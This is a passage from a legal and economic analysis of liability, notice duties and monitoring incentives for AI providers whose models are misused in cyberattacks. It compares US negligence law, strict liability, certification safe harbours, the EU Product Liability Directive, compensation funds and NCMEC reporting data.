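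These arguments matter less in the hospital's case, because a large provider can afford $10 million. The bigger problem is that a provider that must pay for every misuse would refuse many honest users, since most people who ask for code that a criminal could misuse have good reasons. Some would be security staff trying to defend a hospital. Anthropic's safeguards blocked similar work by Hugging Face employees during the July attack. Weil answers that governments should subsidise the beneficial uses of AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidised company would still save money by refusing each risky request. This is persuasive, because no practical subsidy could reward a provider for each useful answer.

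Porcaro took up the idea after that attack in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), and suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable, so that the victim can collect the full amount from either. A would then have to pay even if nobody could find the intruder, and no jury would have to decide what a careful AI company does. But Porcaro's main example is OpenAI's own test, in which the same company was host and user, so it supports strict liability for a company's own agents better than for its customers' crimes. American courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous goods, such as guns, strictly liable for what buyers do with them. Porcaro also concedes that the doctrine has traditionally concerned physical injury and property damage, so without new legislation it might cover little besides the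 scanners.

Rhode Island legislators proposed a strict liability bill in 2025 that would have made developers liable for harm to non-users, unless a user caused the harm intentionally or negligently (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2025). That exception would exclude the hospital. The Senate version died that June (BillTrack50, *RI S0358*, 2025). Four representatives introduced another strict liability bill, *H 8052*, the following February (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026). Gilrein (2026), writing for the industry group TechNet, objected that it would make the state "a national outlier".

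### Immunity for certified providers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes giving developers who meet an independent body's standards immunity from all tort claims over their users' misuse. Ball argues that AI will underlie most economic activity, as electricity and telephone networks do, and that nobody sues the power company when a criminal misuses electricity. Ball also argues that because people use intelligence for almost everything, a developer could foresee almost any crime, so its liability would have no natural limit. Ball adds that lawyers tend to sue the richest company involved rather than the most blameworthy one.

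Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own standards and yearly audits. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use. To discourage them from choosing the most lenient one, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every company that body had certified would lose its protection. The protection would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. It also would not cover a developer's own use of its models, so Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI. Ball also offers a weaker version that gives full protection only below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage.

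The main attraction of this plan is that the standards apply before anyone gets hurt. Even Ramakrishnan, who argued in 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, now thinks it is not enough without such preventive rules. A certifying body could require providers to open serious flags within a day, run an abuse desk and warn victims. If A had followed the first rule, the hospital would have lost $3 million instead of $10 million. However, Ball's list of possible safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests but not warning the people those requests might harm.

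The hospital would lose its right to sue under a bargain it never agreed to, and would get no money in return. Ball complains that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, but under this plan victims would get nothing. The comparison with electricity is also weak, because a power company cannot read a burglar's plans or stop him halfway through the burglary. A fairer bargain would protect certified providers only if they paid into a fund for the people who could no longer sue them.

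California considered a similar plan. In March 2025 a bill, SB 813, offered civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The bill offered full immunity for only about five weeks. By May it offered only a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes a later version built around a state commission and independent verifiers, and names Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. Both houses passed the bill on 30 August 2026, by 67 votes to 6 and 39 to none, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. In mid-September GovBuddy's *SB 813* still described it as a proposed law.

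### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

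Under the directive, only individuals can claim, not companies or public bodies, although an insurer that has compensated someone may be able to sue in that person's place. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss or a breach of privacy by itself.

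If the hospital were in France, it could therefore recover none of its $10 million under the directive. Its patients could not claim merely because a thief had copied their records. But a patient whose condition worsened because the scanners were down might have a claim against A. A woman who developed diagnosed depression after a user made a sexual image of her might also have a claim, if she could show that the image generator was defective.

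A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the injured person by blaming a third party who helped cause the damage. The directive's preamble gives the example of a hacker who exploits a weakness in the product. In that case, A would have to pay the patient in full and then try to recover the money from the intruder at its own expense. A court could reduce the award if the patient had been at fault, but not because the hospital had been careless.

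The patient would first have to prove that A's model was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The preamble's example involves a hacker attacking the defective product, whereas here a criminal used the product to attack the hospital. Courts have not yet decided whether a model is defective because a determined criminal got past its safeguards. Her case would be stronger if the model had carried out the attack at the first request.

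The hospital would have to rely on national law. French law generally requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it, with no special bar on financial loss, so the hospital might do better in a French court than in many American ones. It would still have to prove that A was at fault and that the fault caused its loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped with such claims by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a company's fault and its system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The withdrawal may make only a modest difference to the hospital, since a general-purpose agent would often not count as a high-risk system.

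### Insurance and a fund

Liability does not help victims if the company cannot pay, so Weil wants developers to carry insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A company that could neither afford a policy nor raise enough money from investors could not deploy its model. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) also recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. Insurers would have their own reasons to check a provider's safeguards. But liability insurance covers only what the provider owes, so the hospital would still face the economic-loss rule. Insurers may also find the risk too uncertain to price. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, vaccine makers, day-care centres and local governments struggled to buy insurance because nobody could predict what courts would award.

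The hospital may have its own cyberattack insurance, and the insurer could pay without determining whose model the intruder used. This is probably the quickest way for the hospital to get money, and the insurer could sue A afterwards. However, the likely victims pay the premiums, and a small clinic may not have bought a policy.

A fund could pay victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. The United States has run one for vaccine injuries since 1988. Manufacturers pay a 75-cent tax on each dose for every disease it protects against, and most injured people must apply to the programme before they can sue a manufacturer. If the injury is on an official list and began within the stated time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. The programme caps each payment for pain and suffering at $250,000. By 2025 it had paid more than $5 billion on about 12,000 claims. Ball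 reports an estimate that 85 per cent of the programme's money reaches the victims.

AI providers could pay a similar levy on their income from hosted models. A victim would have to prove its losses and show a strong match between a provider's logs and the attack, but not which of two models had contributed more. If the fund paid 60 per cent of proven losses, up to $5 million, the hospital would receive $5 million and still have a reason to update its software. A levy of 0.5 per cent on $100 billion of revenue would raise $500 million a year, enough for 100 payments of that size. The fund could then recover money from A for leaving the flag unread, so that careful providers did not pay for careless ones.

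It would often be hard to trace the harm to a provider. A medical record shows which vaccine a patient received, but a hacked hospital may not know which provider to ask, and the provider may have deleted its logs. If the intruder had used an open-weight model on his own computer, there would be no logs to check and perhaps no provider to pay the levy.

Ramakrishnan also doubts that a public compensation scheme should be limited to injuries caused by AI. A second hospital could lose $10 million to a hacker with ordinary tools and receive nothing. Treating the two hospitals differently is defensible while providers earn money from the models that criminals use and can do something to stop the criminals. But if nearly every hacker comes to use a hosted model for something, the fund would become general insurance against cybercrime, paid for by AI customers.

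### The same $10 million under each scheme

To compare the schemes, suppose a jury finds the intruder 60 per cent responsible, A 20 per cent and the hospital 20 per cent. B owes nothing in negligence, because answering an ordinary question about old software was not careless. If the intruder cannot pay, some American states would make A pay only its own 20 per cent, while others would make it cover the intruder's 60 per cent as well, leaving the hospital to bear only its own 20 per cent.

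| Scheme | What the hospital must prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| American negligence law today | A owed it a duty, and reading the flag promptly would have saved the scanners | A pays $400,000, or $1.6 million if it must cover the intruder's share |
| Negligence with a wider duty | The same, but financial losses count too | A pays $1.4 million, or $5.6 million if it must cover the intruder's share |
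| Strict liability extended to financial loss | A's agent caused the losses | A pays $8 million |
| Ball's safe harbour, with both providers certified | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence | Nobody, unless three days' delay counts as gross negligence |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The hospital cannot claim | A pays an injured patient who proves a defect, damage and causation |
| Compulsory liability insurance | Whatever the underlying liability rule requires | A's insurer pays what A owes, up to the policy limit |
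| A fund like the one described above | Its losses and a strong match in a provider's logs | The fund pays $5 million |

The negligence figures are low partly because the hospital can claim only for losses that a prompt review would have prevented. Those losses come to $7 million, and the economic-loss rule currently lets the hospital claim only $2 million of that. Strict liability covers the whole $10 million, less the hospital's share, because the hospital does not have to show what a careful reviewer would have done.

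A would probably argue that the intruder could have used another model. His month of failure with ordinary tools suggests that he needed a capable model, but not that he needed A's. If courts accepted this argument, each of five similar providers could point to the other four, and none would pay. Courts should reject it, just as they would hold a gunman responsible for killing a man someone else was about to poison.

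B has a better defence, even under strict liability, which covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity unusually dangerous. Saying that a program is out of date is not unusually dangerous. If a court disagreed, A and B would each be liable for the full $8 million. The hospital could collect it from either, and the two companies would have to settle between themselves how much each had contributed.

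## How each duty changes the incentive to monitor

A provider can warn the clinic only if it notices the attack, and American law does not generally require it to look. If every attack it finds brings a risk of being sued, it may prefer to monitor less, as Wilkinson worried in *Zeran*. Legal scholars studied this problem long before AI providers existed, mostly for accountants, employers and internet companies.

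### Why a company might prefer not to know

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they might have prevented but did not commit or mainly benefit from. Kraakman called such people gatekeepers because they can disrupt the misconduct by refusing to cooperate. An accountant can refuse to sign accounts containing a client's false figures, and an AI provider can stop the agent.

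In *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, Lichtman and Posner (2004) applied this idea to internet providers whose subscribers spread computer viruses. They argued that gatekeeper liability is unnecessary in some cases. If a delivery driver is easy to identify and can pay for any accident, he and his employer can divide the risk in their contract, whatever the law says. Virus writers are hard to find and can't pay for the damage, and victims can't negotiate with every internet provider in advance, so somebody else may need to be liable. Lichtman and Posner looked for a company able to detect or prevent the harm. An internet provider could compare a customer's traffic with their past behaviour, as banks do to catch card thieves. They gave less weight to a second argument, that a company which pays for the harm its service causes will charge more, so people will use the service less.

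The argument fits AI providers well, since they can see the commands of hackers who may never be caught. But Lichtman and Posner assumed that liability would make companies monitor more closely, which may be wrong if victims learn whom to sue only because the company was monitoring.

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) identified this problem in companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) illustrates it with a securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls. The recordings deter some brokers from fraud, which reduces the firm's liability, but they also provide evidence of any fraud that still happens, which increases it.

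In their numerical example, five employees break the law if the firm does not monitor, and the authorities catch one in five, so the firm can expect to pay one fine. If it monitors, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the firm can expect to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. Increasing the fine does not help, because it makes monitoring even more expensive.

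Arlen and Kraakman distinguish monitoring from preventive measures, which make a crime harder to commit but no easier to detect, such as locking a warehouse. Strict liability gives a firm a good incentive to take preventive measures, because the firm saves money on every crime it prevents. For an AI provider, training a model to refuse criminal requests is mostly preventive, while reviewing logs is monitoring. Strict liability could therefore lead a provider to build a safer model but employ fewer people to read the logs.

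Some current proposals would increase the legal risk of monitoring. *Operational Agency* (2026) would treat developers as knowing about any risk flagged in their own system's logs or internal assessments. This is a reasonable way to deal with companies that ignore warnings, but a company with a better classifier would face more potential liability because it would flag more risks. The proposal also treats developers as knowing what a reasonable inquiry would have found, which reduces the advantage of having a poor classifier. Still, a victim can prove that a risk was flagged much more easily than what an inquiry nobody made would have found.

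*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a similar problem in cyber insurance, where companies bury the findings of investigations so that they don't become evidence of negligence. It predicts the same for AI. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits could also discourage providers from monitoring users, because the families rely heavily on the fact that OpenAI's staff had reviewed the account, and OpenAI would have been easier to defend if they hadn't.

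### A provider facing 100 attacks

Suppose criminals use a provider's model for 100 attacks a year, and each costs its victim $1 million. Promptly notifying a victim halves the loss. The provider now catches 20 of the attacks and could catch 80 by spending another $10 million a year on monitoring. The 60 extra notices would save victims $30 million, which is $20 million more than the added monitoring would cost.

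If the provider has no duty to victims, it would pay $10 million and gain nothing, because all the savings go to strangers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws the general point from the economics of accident law that when several parties could each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will tend to spend too little on prevention. Real providers have other reasons to monitor, such as protecting customers whose keys have been stolen, but they seem to disclose little voluntarily. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that the companies involved made to the American securities regulator, and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. The filings are for investors and would not show private warnings, so this is only indirect evidence about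 notice to victims.

Now suppose the provider must notify the victim of every attack it finds, and each notice costs it an average of $0.2 million in legal exposure. Better monitoring would raise the number of notices from 20 to 80, adding $12 million to the $10 million cost of the monitoring itself. The total of $22 million is more than twice what better monitoring costs without the duty. The provider might even cut back its current monitoring, since it saves $0.2 million for every attack it no longer finds. A duty of assistance has a similar effect. If helping each victim takes $50,000 of staff time, the cost of better monitoring rises by another $3 million.

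Strict liability gives the provider an incentive to improve its monitoring if victims can always trace the attack to it. With current monitoring, the provider pays $10 million to the 20 victims it warned and $80 million to the others. With better monitoring, it pays $40 million to the 80 it warned, $20 million to the others and $10 million for the monitoring. Its total cost falls from $90 million to $70 million, so it chooses the better monitoring.

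The result reverses if victims learn of the provider's role only from its notices. The provider then pays only the victims it notifies, which costs $10 million now and would cost $40 million with better monitoring. Including the cost of the monitoring itself, the provider's total would rise from $10 million to $50 million, so it chooses not to improve its monitoring.

Most real cases would fall in between. If *q* is the share of unwarned victims who trace the attack, the provider's cost in millions of dollars is 10 + 80*q* with current monitoring and 50 + 20*q* with better monitoring. Better monitoring is cheaper only if *q* is above two-thirds. Larger damages could help if *q* is between one-half and two-thirds, but if *q* is below one-half, they make the provider even less willing to monitor.

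The true share is probably low, since few criminals leave their conversations with a model in public view as the attacker in Mexico did. This also weakens negligence law, which in principle would hold a provider liable for monitoring badly, because a victim who never hears of the provider cannot sue it.

### Making it worthwhile to look

One remedy is to bar a victim from suing over an attack if the provider warned the victim promptly, say, within 24 hours of finding it. Notices then cost the provider almost nothing, and the total cost of better monitoring falls from $22 million to $10 million. But if the provider has no other liability, it still gains nothing by spending the $10 million. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had tried something similar with pollution, adopting some form of privilege for companies' internal environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman judged that these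 laws gave companies too little incentive to monitor, investigate and report.

Protection works much better if the provider remains strictly liable to the victims it fails to warn. Suppose half of the unwarned victims can trace the attack. With current monitoring, the provider pays 40 victims $1 million each. With better monitoring, it pays 10 victims and spends $10 million on the monitoring, so its total cost falls from $40 million to $20 million. Better monitoring saves the provider money whenever more than one in six unwarned victims can trace the attack, compared with two in three without the protection.

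An abuse desk would help more victims trace attacks, which would strengthen the provider's incentive to find attacks first. However, the provider would run the desk and could save money by answering "no match" or deleting its logs early. A regulator would need to check the desk's answers and set a minimum period for keeping flagged records.

The protection leaves warned victims to bear the other half of their losses, a total of $40 million if the provider catches 80 attacks. The law could let them recover half of this, but the provider would then choose better monitoring only if at least 42 per cent of unwarned victims could trace the attack. A fund financed by a levy on revenue would weaken the incentive to monitor less, because the levy does not increase when the provider sends another notice.

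It is also hard to decide how broad immunity for reporting should be. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, examines a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, based on money-laundering rules, that lawyers, bankers and accountants should report suspicions about their clients to a regulator in exchange for immunity. Because the duty begins with mere suspicion, these professionals would find it harder to avoid responsibility by not asking questions. But Tuch points out that if the immunity is narrow, a banker who reports a suspicion has admitted to seeing warning signs and must investigate even more thoroughly to avoid liability. If it is broad, the banker may stop checking after reporting.

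An AI provider with broad immunity could notify the clinic by email and leave the agent running. The immunity should therefore cover claims arising from what the notice reveals, but not claims about what the provider failed to do afterwards.

A legislature could also require the better monitoring directly and send auditors to check it. If the fine for failing an audit is $30 million and auditors catch every failing provider, a provider will spend the $10 million on better monitoring. If auditors catch only half of failing providers, the expected fine is $15 million. That is still more than the $10 million monitoring costs when notices are protected, but less than the $22 million it costs when each notice carries legal exposure. A monitoring standard therefore works best together with protection for notices.

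The table compares the provider's yearly costs under these rules. It leaves out the cost of current monitoring, which is the same in every row.

| Rule | Current monitoring | Better monitoring | Does it pay to monitor better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | $0 | $10 million | No |
| Duty of notice, with $0.2 million of exposure per notice | $4 million | $26 million | No |
| Strict liability, all victims can trace the attack | $90 million | $70 million | Yes |
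| Strict liability, victims learn only from notices | $10 million | $50 million | No |
| Protected notices and no other liability | $0 | $10 million | No |
| Protected notices, strict liability to unwarned victims, half of whom can trace the attack | $40 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Protected notices and an audited standard with a $30 million fine, half of failing providers caught | $15 million | $10 million | Yes |

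Arlen and Kraakman also favour duties over strict liability to encourage monitoring, because under a duty, a firm that monitors properly is not punished for what it finds. They argue that even a badly drafted duty will produce some monitoring, while strict liability may produce none. But they would keep some liability for firms that fulfil every duty, so that prices reflect the harm and firms still look for preventive measures that no regulator has thought of.

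Another reason to keep some liability is that audits can be superficial. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models an AI company and a business customer that finds it costly to switch suppliers, and concludes that the company can visibly comply while doing little to reduce risk. In the model, liability for actual harm still has an effect when outsiders cannot easily verify what the company does. But as the 100 attacks show, such liability works only if somebody can connect the harm to the company.

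A provider might also persuade auditors that better monitoring is impossible or too expensive. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes that outsiders with no commercial ties to the developer review such claims. These reviewers would have access to the developer's monitoring systems and cost estimates and could publish their findings. The proposal concerns harm to users, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, but third-party victims need such review even more because they can't see the service at all.

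Auditors can easily confirm that a provider has installed a classifier, but they have a harder time telling whether tired reviewers are reading its flags carefully. Auditors could find out by staging 50 fake attacks on servers they own and counting the warnings the provider sends. A provider that catches a fifth of attacks would send about 10, and one that catches four-fifths would send about 40.

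Governments can also impose such duties without a liability law. In June 2026 the United States restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) notes that the government lifted the restriction on conditions that included detecting security risks and reporting malicious activity.

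### A real duty to report, with no duty to search

American law on child sexual abuse images offers a partial test of the theory. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* requires online companies to report such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) "as soon as reasonably possible" after they gain actual knowledge of it. NCMEC passes the reports to the police. A company with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly and wilfully fails to report, and up to $1 million after that. The section does not require companies to monitor their users or the content of messages. *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions* protects companies, with some exceptions, from claims over the reports they make.

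In the example, this law removes most of the $0.2 million of exposure per notice but gives companies no legal reason to spend the $10 million. The theory predicts that companies with their own reasons to search will send many reports and the rest will send few. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* fits this prediction. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send them, but just over 300 did so that year, and five companies sent more than three-quarters of the total. Some of the companies that sent none may have had nothing to report.

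The figures also show that companies with no duty to search do so more than the example implies. Software can easily find known images by comparing hashes, and no company wants the public to learn that it ignored such material. Detecting an intrusion takes more judgement, and the public may be less outraged if a company misses one.

About 1.5 million of the 2025 reports were connected to generative AI. More than 1.1 million of these came from Amazon AI Services, which found suspected abuse images in data it had collected to train its models. Apart from those, more than 182,000 reports concerned offenders who possessed AI-generated abuse material, made it or tried to make it. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports in the first half of the year. That was roughly 80 times as many as in the same period of 2024, according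 to a Wired report cited by MediaPost. Some of the increase may come from more users or better detection, so it doesn't measure how much abuse increased.

Congress could not add a duty to search without putting prosecutions at risk. American courts have usually treated these searches as private, with no warrant needed, partly because the law leaves companies free not to make them. If the government required the search, a defendant could argue that the company was acting as its agent and that the evidence should be excluded. A monitoring standard for AI providers might prompt the same argument when prosecutors try to use the logs. The provider could still use the logs to warn the clinic.

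### Useless reports

Amazon's reports show what can go wrong when a company finds it safer to report too much than too little. Its AI division sent 30,759 reports in all of 2024 and 380,000 in the first half of 2025, Pfefferkorn notes. Amazon had found matches with known images of real children and said that none of the material was AI-generated, but newspaper readers and legislators took the reports as evidence of large numbers of AI-generated images. The confusion arose partly because NCMEC's form had a single box for "Generative AI", which companies ticked for different reasons.

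Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports that Amazon said it had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives. Amazon also said that tools for scanning training data cannot provide as much detail as products with users. That is partly fair, since material copied from the web isn't tied to a customer account. But NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the file nor its hash, and that Amazon had chosen not to provide more information. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that officials are concerned the missing information about sources could keep the police from finding perpetrators and protecting victims.

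NCMEC now publishes a list of companies whose reports mostly lack the information needed to locate an offence. The list for 2025 included Amazon AI Services, X.AI and Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot service. NCMEC says that reports from Amazon and X.AI improved significantly in early 2026. Bloomberg had exposed the problem with Amazon's reports in January, and the bad publicity may have helped.

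A notice rule for intrusions could produce the same flood, because a provider protected by sending notices has a reason to send one for every flag. The law should therefore protect only notices that include specific evidence. If each false alarm costs an organisation $2,000 of staff time, the provider in the example could send 10,000 a year before their cost cancelled out the $20 million overall gain from better monitoring. But administrators would probably stop reading the warnings long before that, and a true warning would then no longer halve the loss.

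### Privacy and contracts without records

The $10 million cost of better monitoring also leaves out users' loss of privacy. If the provider has 10 million users and each would pay $2 a year to avoid the extra scrutiny, that loss would cancel the $20 million gain. Lichtman and Posner accept that privacy can outweigh the case for liability. A telephone company could catch more crank callers by studying everyone's calls, but they doubt that it should be liable for not doing so, partly because the monitoring would also interfere with many legitimate calls.

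One proposal for internet traffic is that companies keep encrypted records of the size and timing of messages and release them only to police with a court order. Such records would not be enough for an AI provider, which usually has to examine the commands to recognise an attack. The provider could have software scan the commands and let staff read only the part of a session that caused a serious flag. Auditors could then count how often staff opened conversations that turned out to be harmless and how many attacks they caught.

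Zero-retention contracts protect privacy better, but they also make it easier for a provider not to know about misuse. Lichtman and Posner want courts to be sceptical of companies that choose to be unable to detect wrongdoing, and compare these companies with taxi firms that put each cab in a separate company to limit what accident victims can collect. The comparison is only partly fair to AI providers, because banks and hospitals have good reasons to ask for zero-retention contracts. But if a provider owes notice only of misuse that appears in its records, each of these contracts reduces its exposure, which gives it a reason to sell more of them.

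A rule could require the provider to scan zero-retention traffic as it passes through and, if the scan flags something serious, to keep the relevant part for a few days. Some customers would object, as they did when Anthropic required 30 days' retention. Even if the provider missed half of the 60 extra attacks because of zero-retention contracts, better monitoring would still save victims $15 million at a cost of $10 million.

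When customers store their own logs, the duty to warn could fall on whoever reviews the flag. A bank whose stolen key was used against the clinic may fear being sued for losing the key and fix the problem quietly. Any protection for prompt notice should therefore extend to the bank.

### Smaller providers

Much of the cost of monitoring is the same for a small company as for a large one. Better monitoring might still cost $10 million for a provider whose model is used for only 10 attacks a year, but it would save victims $3 million. With these figures, the spending is worthwhile only if the model is used for about 33 or more attacks a year.

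Completely exempting small providers would draw criminals to them. A better rule would require cheap measures of every provider, such as an abuse contact and notice of confirmed attacks, and require round-the-clock review only above a certain size. Small providers could also share a monitoring service. The law on child abuse images sets lower maximum fines for companies with fewer than 100 million monthly users, but it imposes the same duty to report on companies of all sizes. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) similarly notes that some precautions for open-weight models, such as releasing a model in stages, can be harder on small developers and academics than on large companies.

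Strict liability is a poor substitute for these duties if the company is small. Arlen and Kraakman, like Ramakrishnan, note that duty-based rules can work better for firms that might go bankrupt.

### Attackers who move to open-weight models

Better monitoring will drive some attackers to open-weight models. Suppose 25 of the 100 attackers leave and do just as much damage elsewhere, and the provider catches 80 per cent of those who stay. It would send 60 notices instead of 20. The extra notices would save victims $20 million, and the monitoring would cost $10 million. If 50 attackers left, the savings would only equal the cost.

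These figures are probably too pessimistic, because some attackers, especially beginners, would fail or give up without the hosted model. Skilled attackers will find it easier to switch to another model, so the attackers who leave may be the most dangerous. Riegler and colleagues conclude from experiments with small open-weight models that restricting access to one powerful model is necessary but not sufficient.

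A provider benefits when criminals switch to other models, even if their victims are no better off. Suppose the provider is strictly liable, every victim can trace the attack, and better monitoring drives away 50 attackers. The provider's total cost falls from $90 million to $40 million. Victims' losses fall only from $90 million to $80 million, because the 50 attacks carried out with other models still cause $1 million in losses each. A regulator that judged the provider by the number of attacks carried out through its own service would overestimate how much the monitoring helped victims.

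Developers could respond by releasing their models' weights, which would free them from monitoring and reporting. A large provider is unlikely to give away its main product to save a few tens of millions of dollars, but a smaller developer that earns little from hosting might. Developers of open-weight models would therefore need separate duties that apply before release, such as testing whether a model can carry out intrusions and reducing its ability to do so. Liability would discourage these precautions less than it discourages reading logs, because making a model safer does not help victims find out whom to sue.
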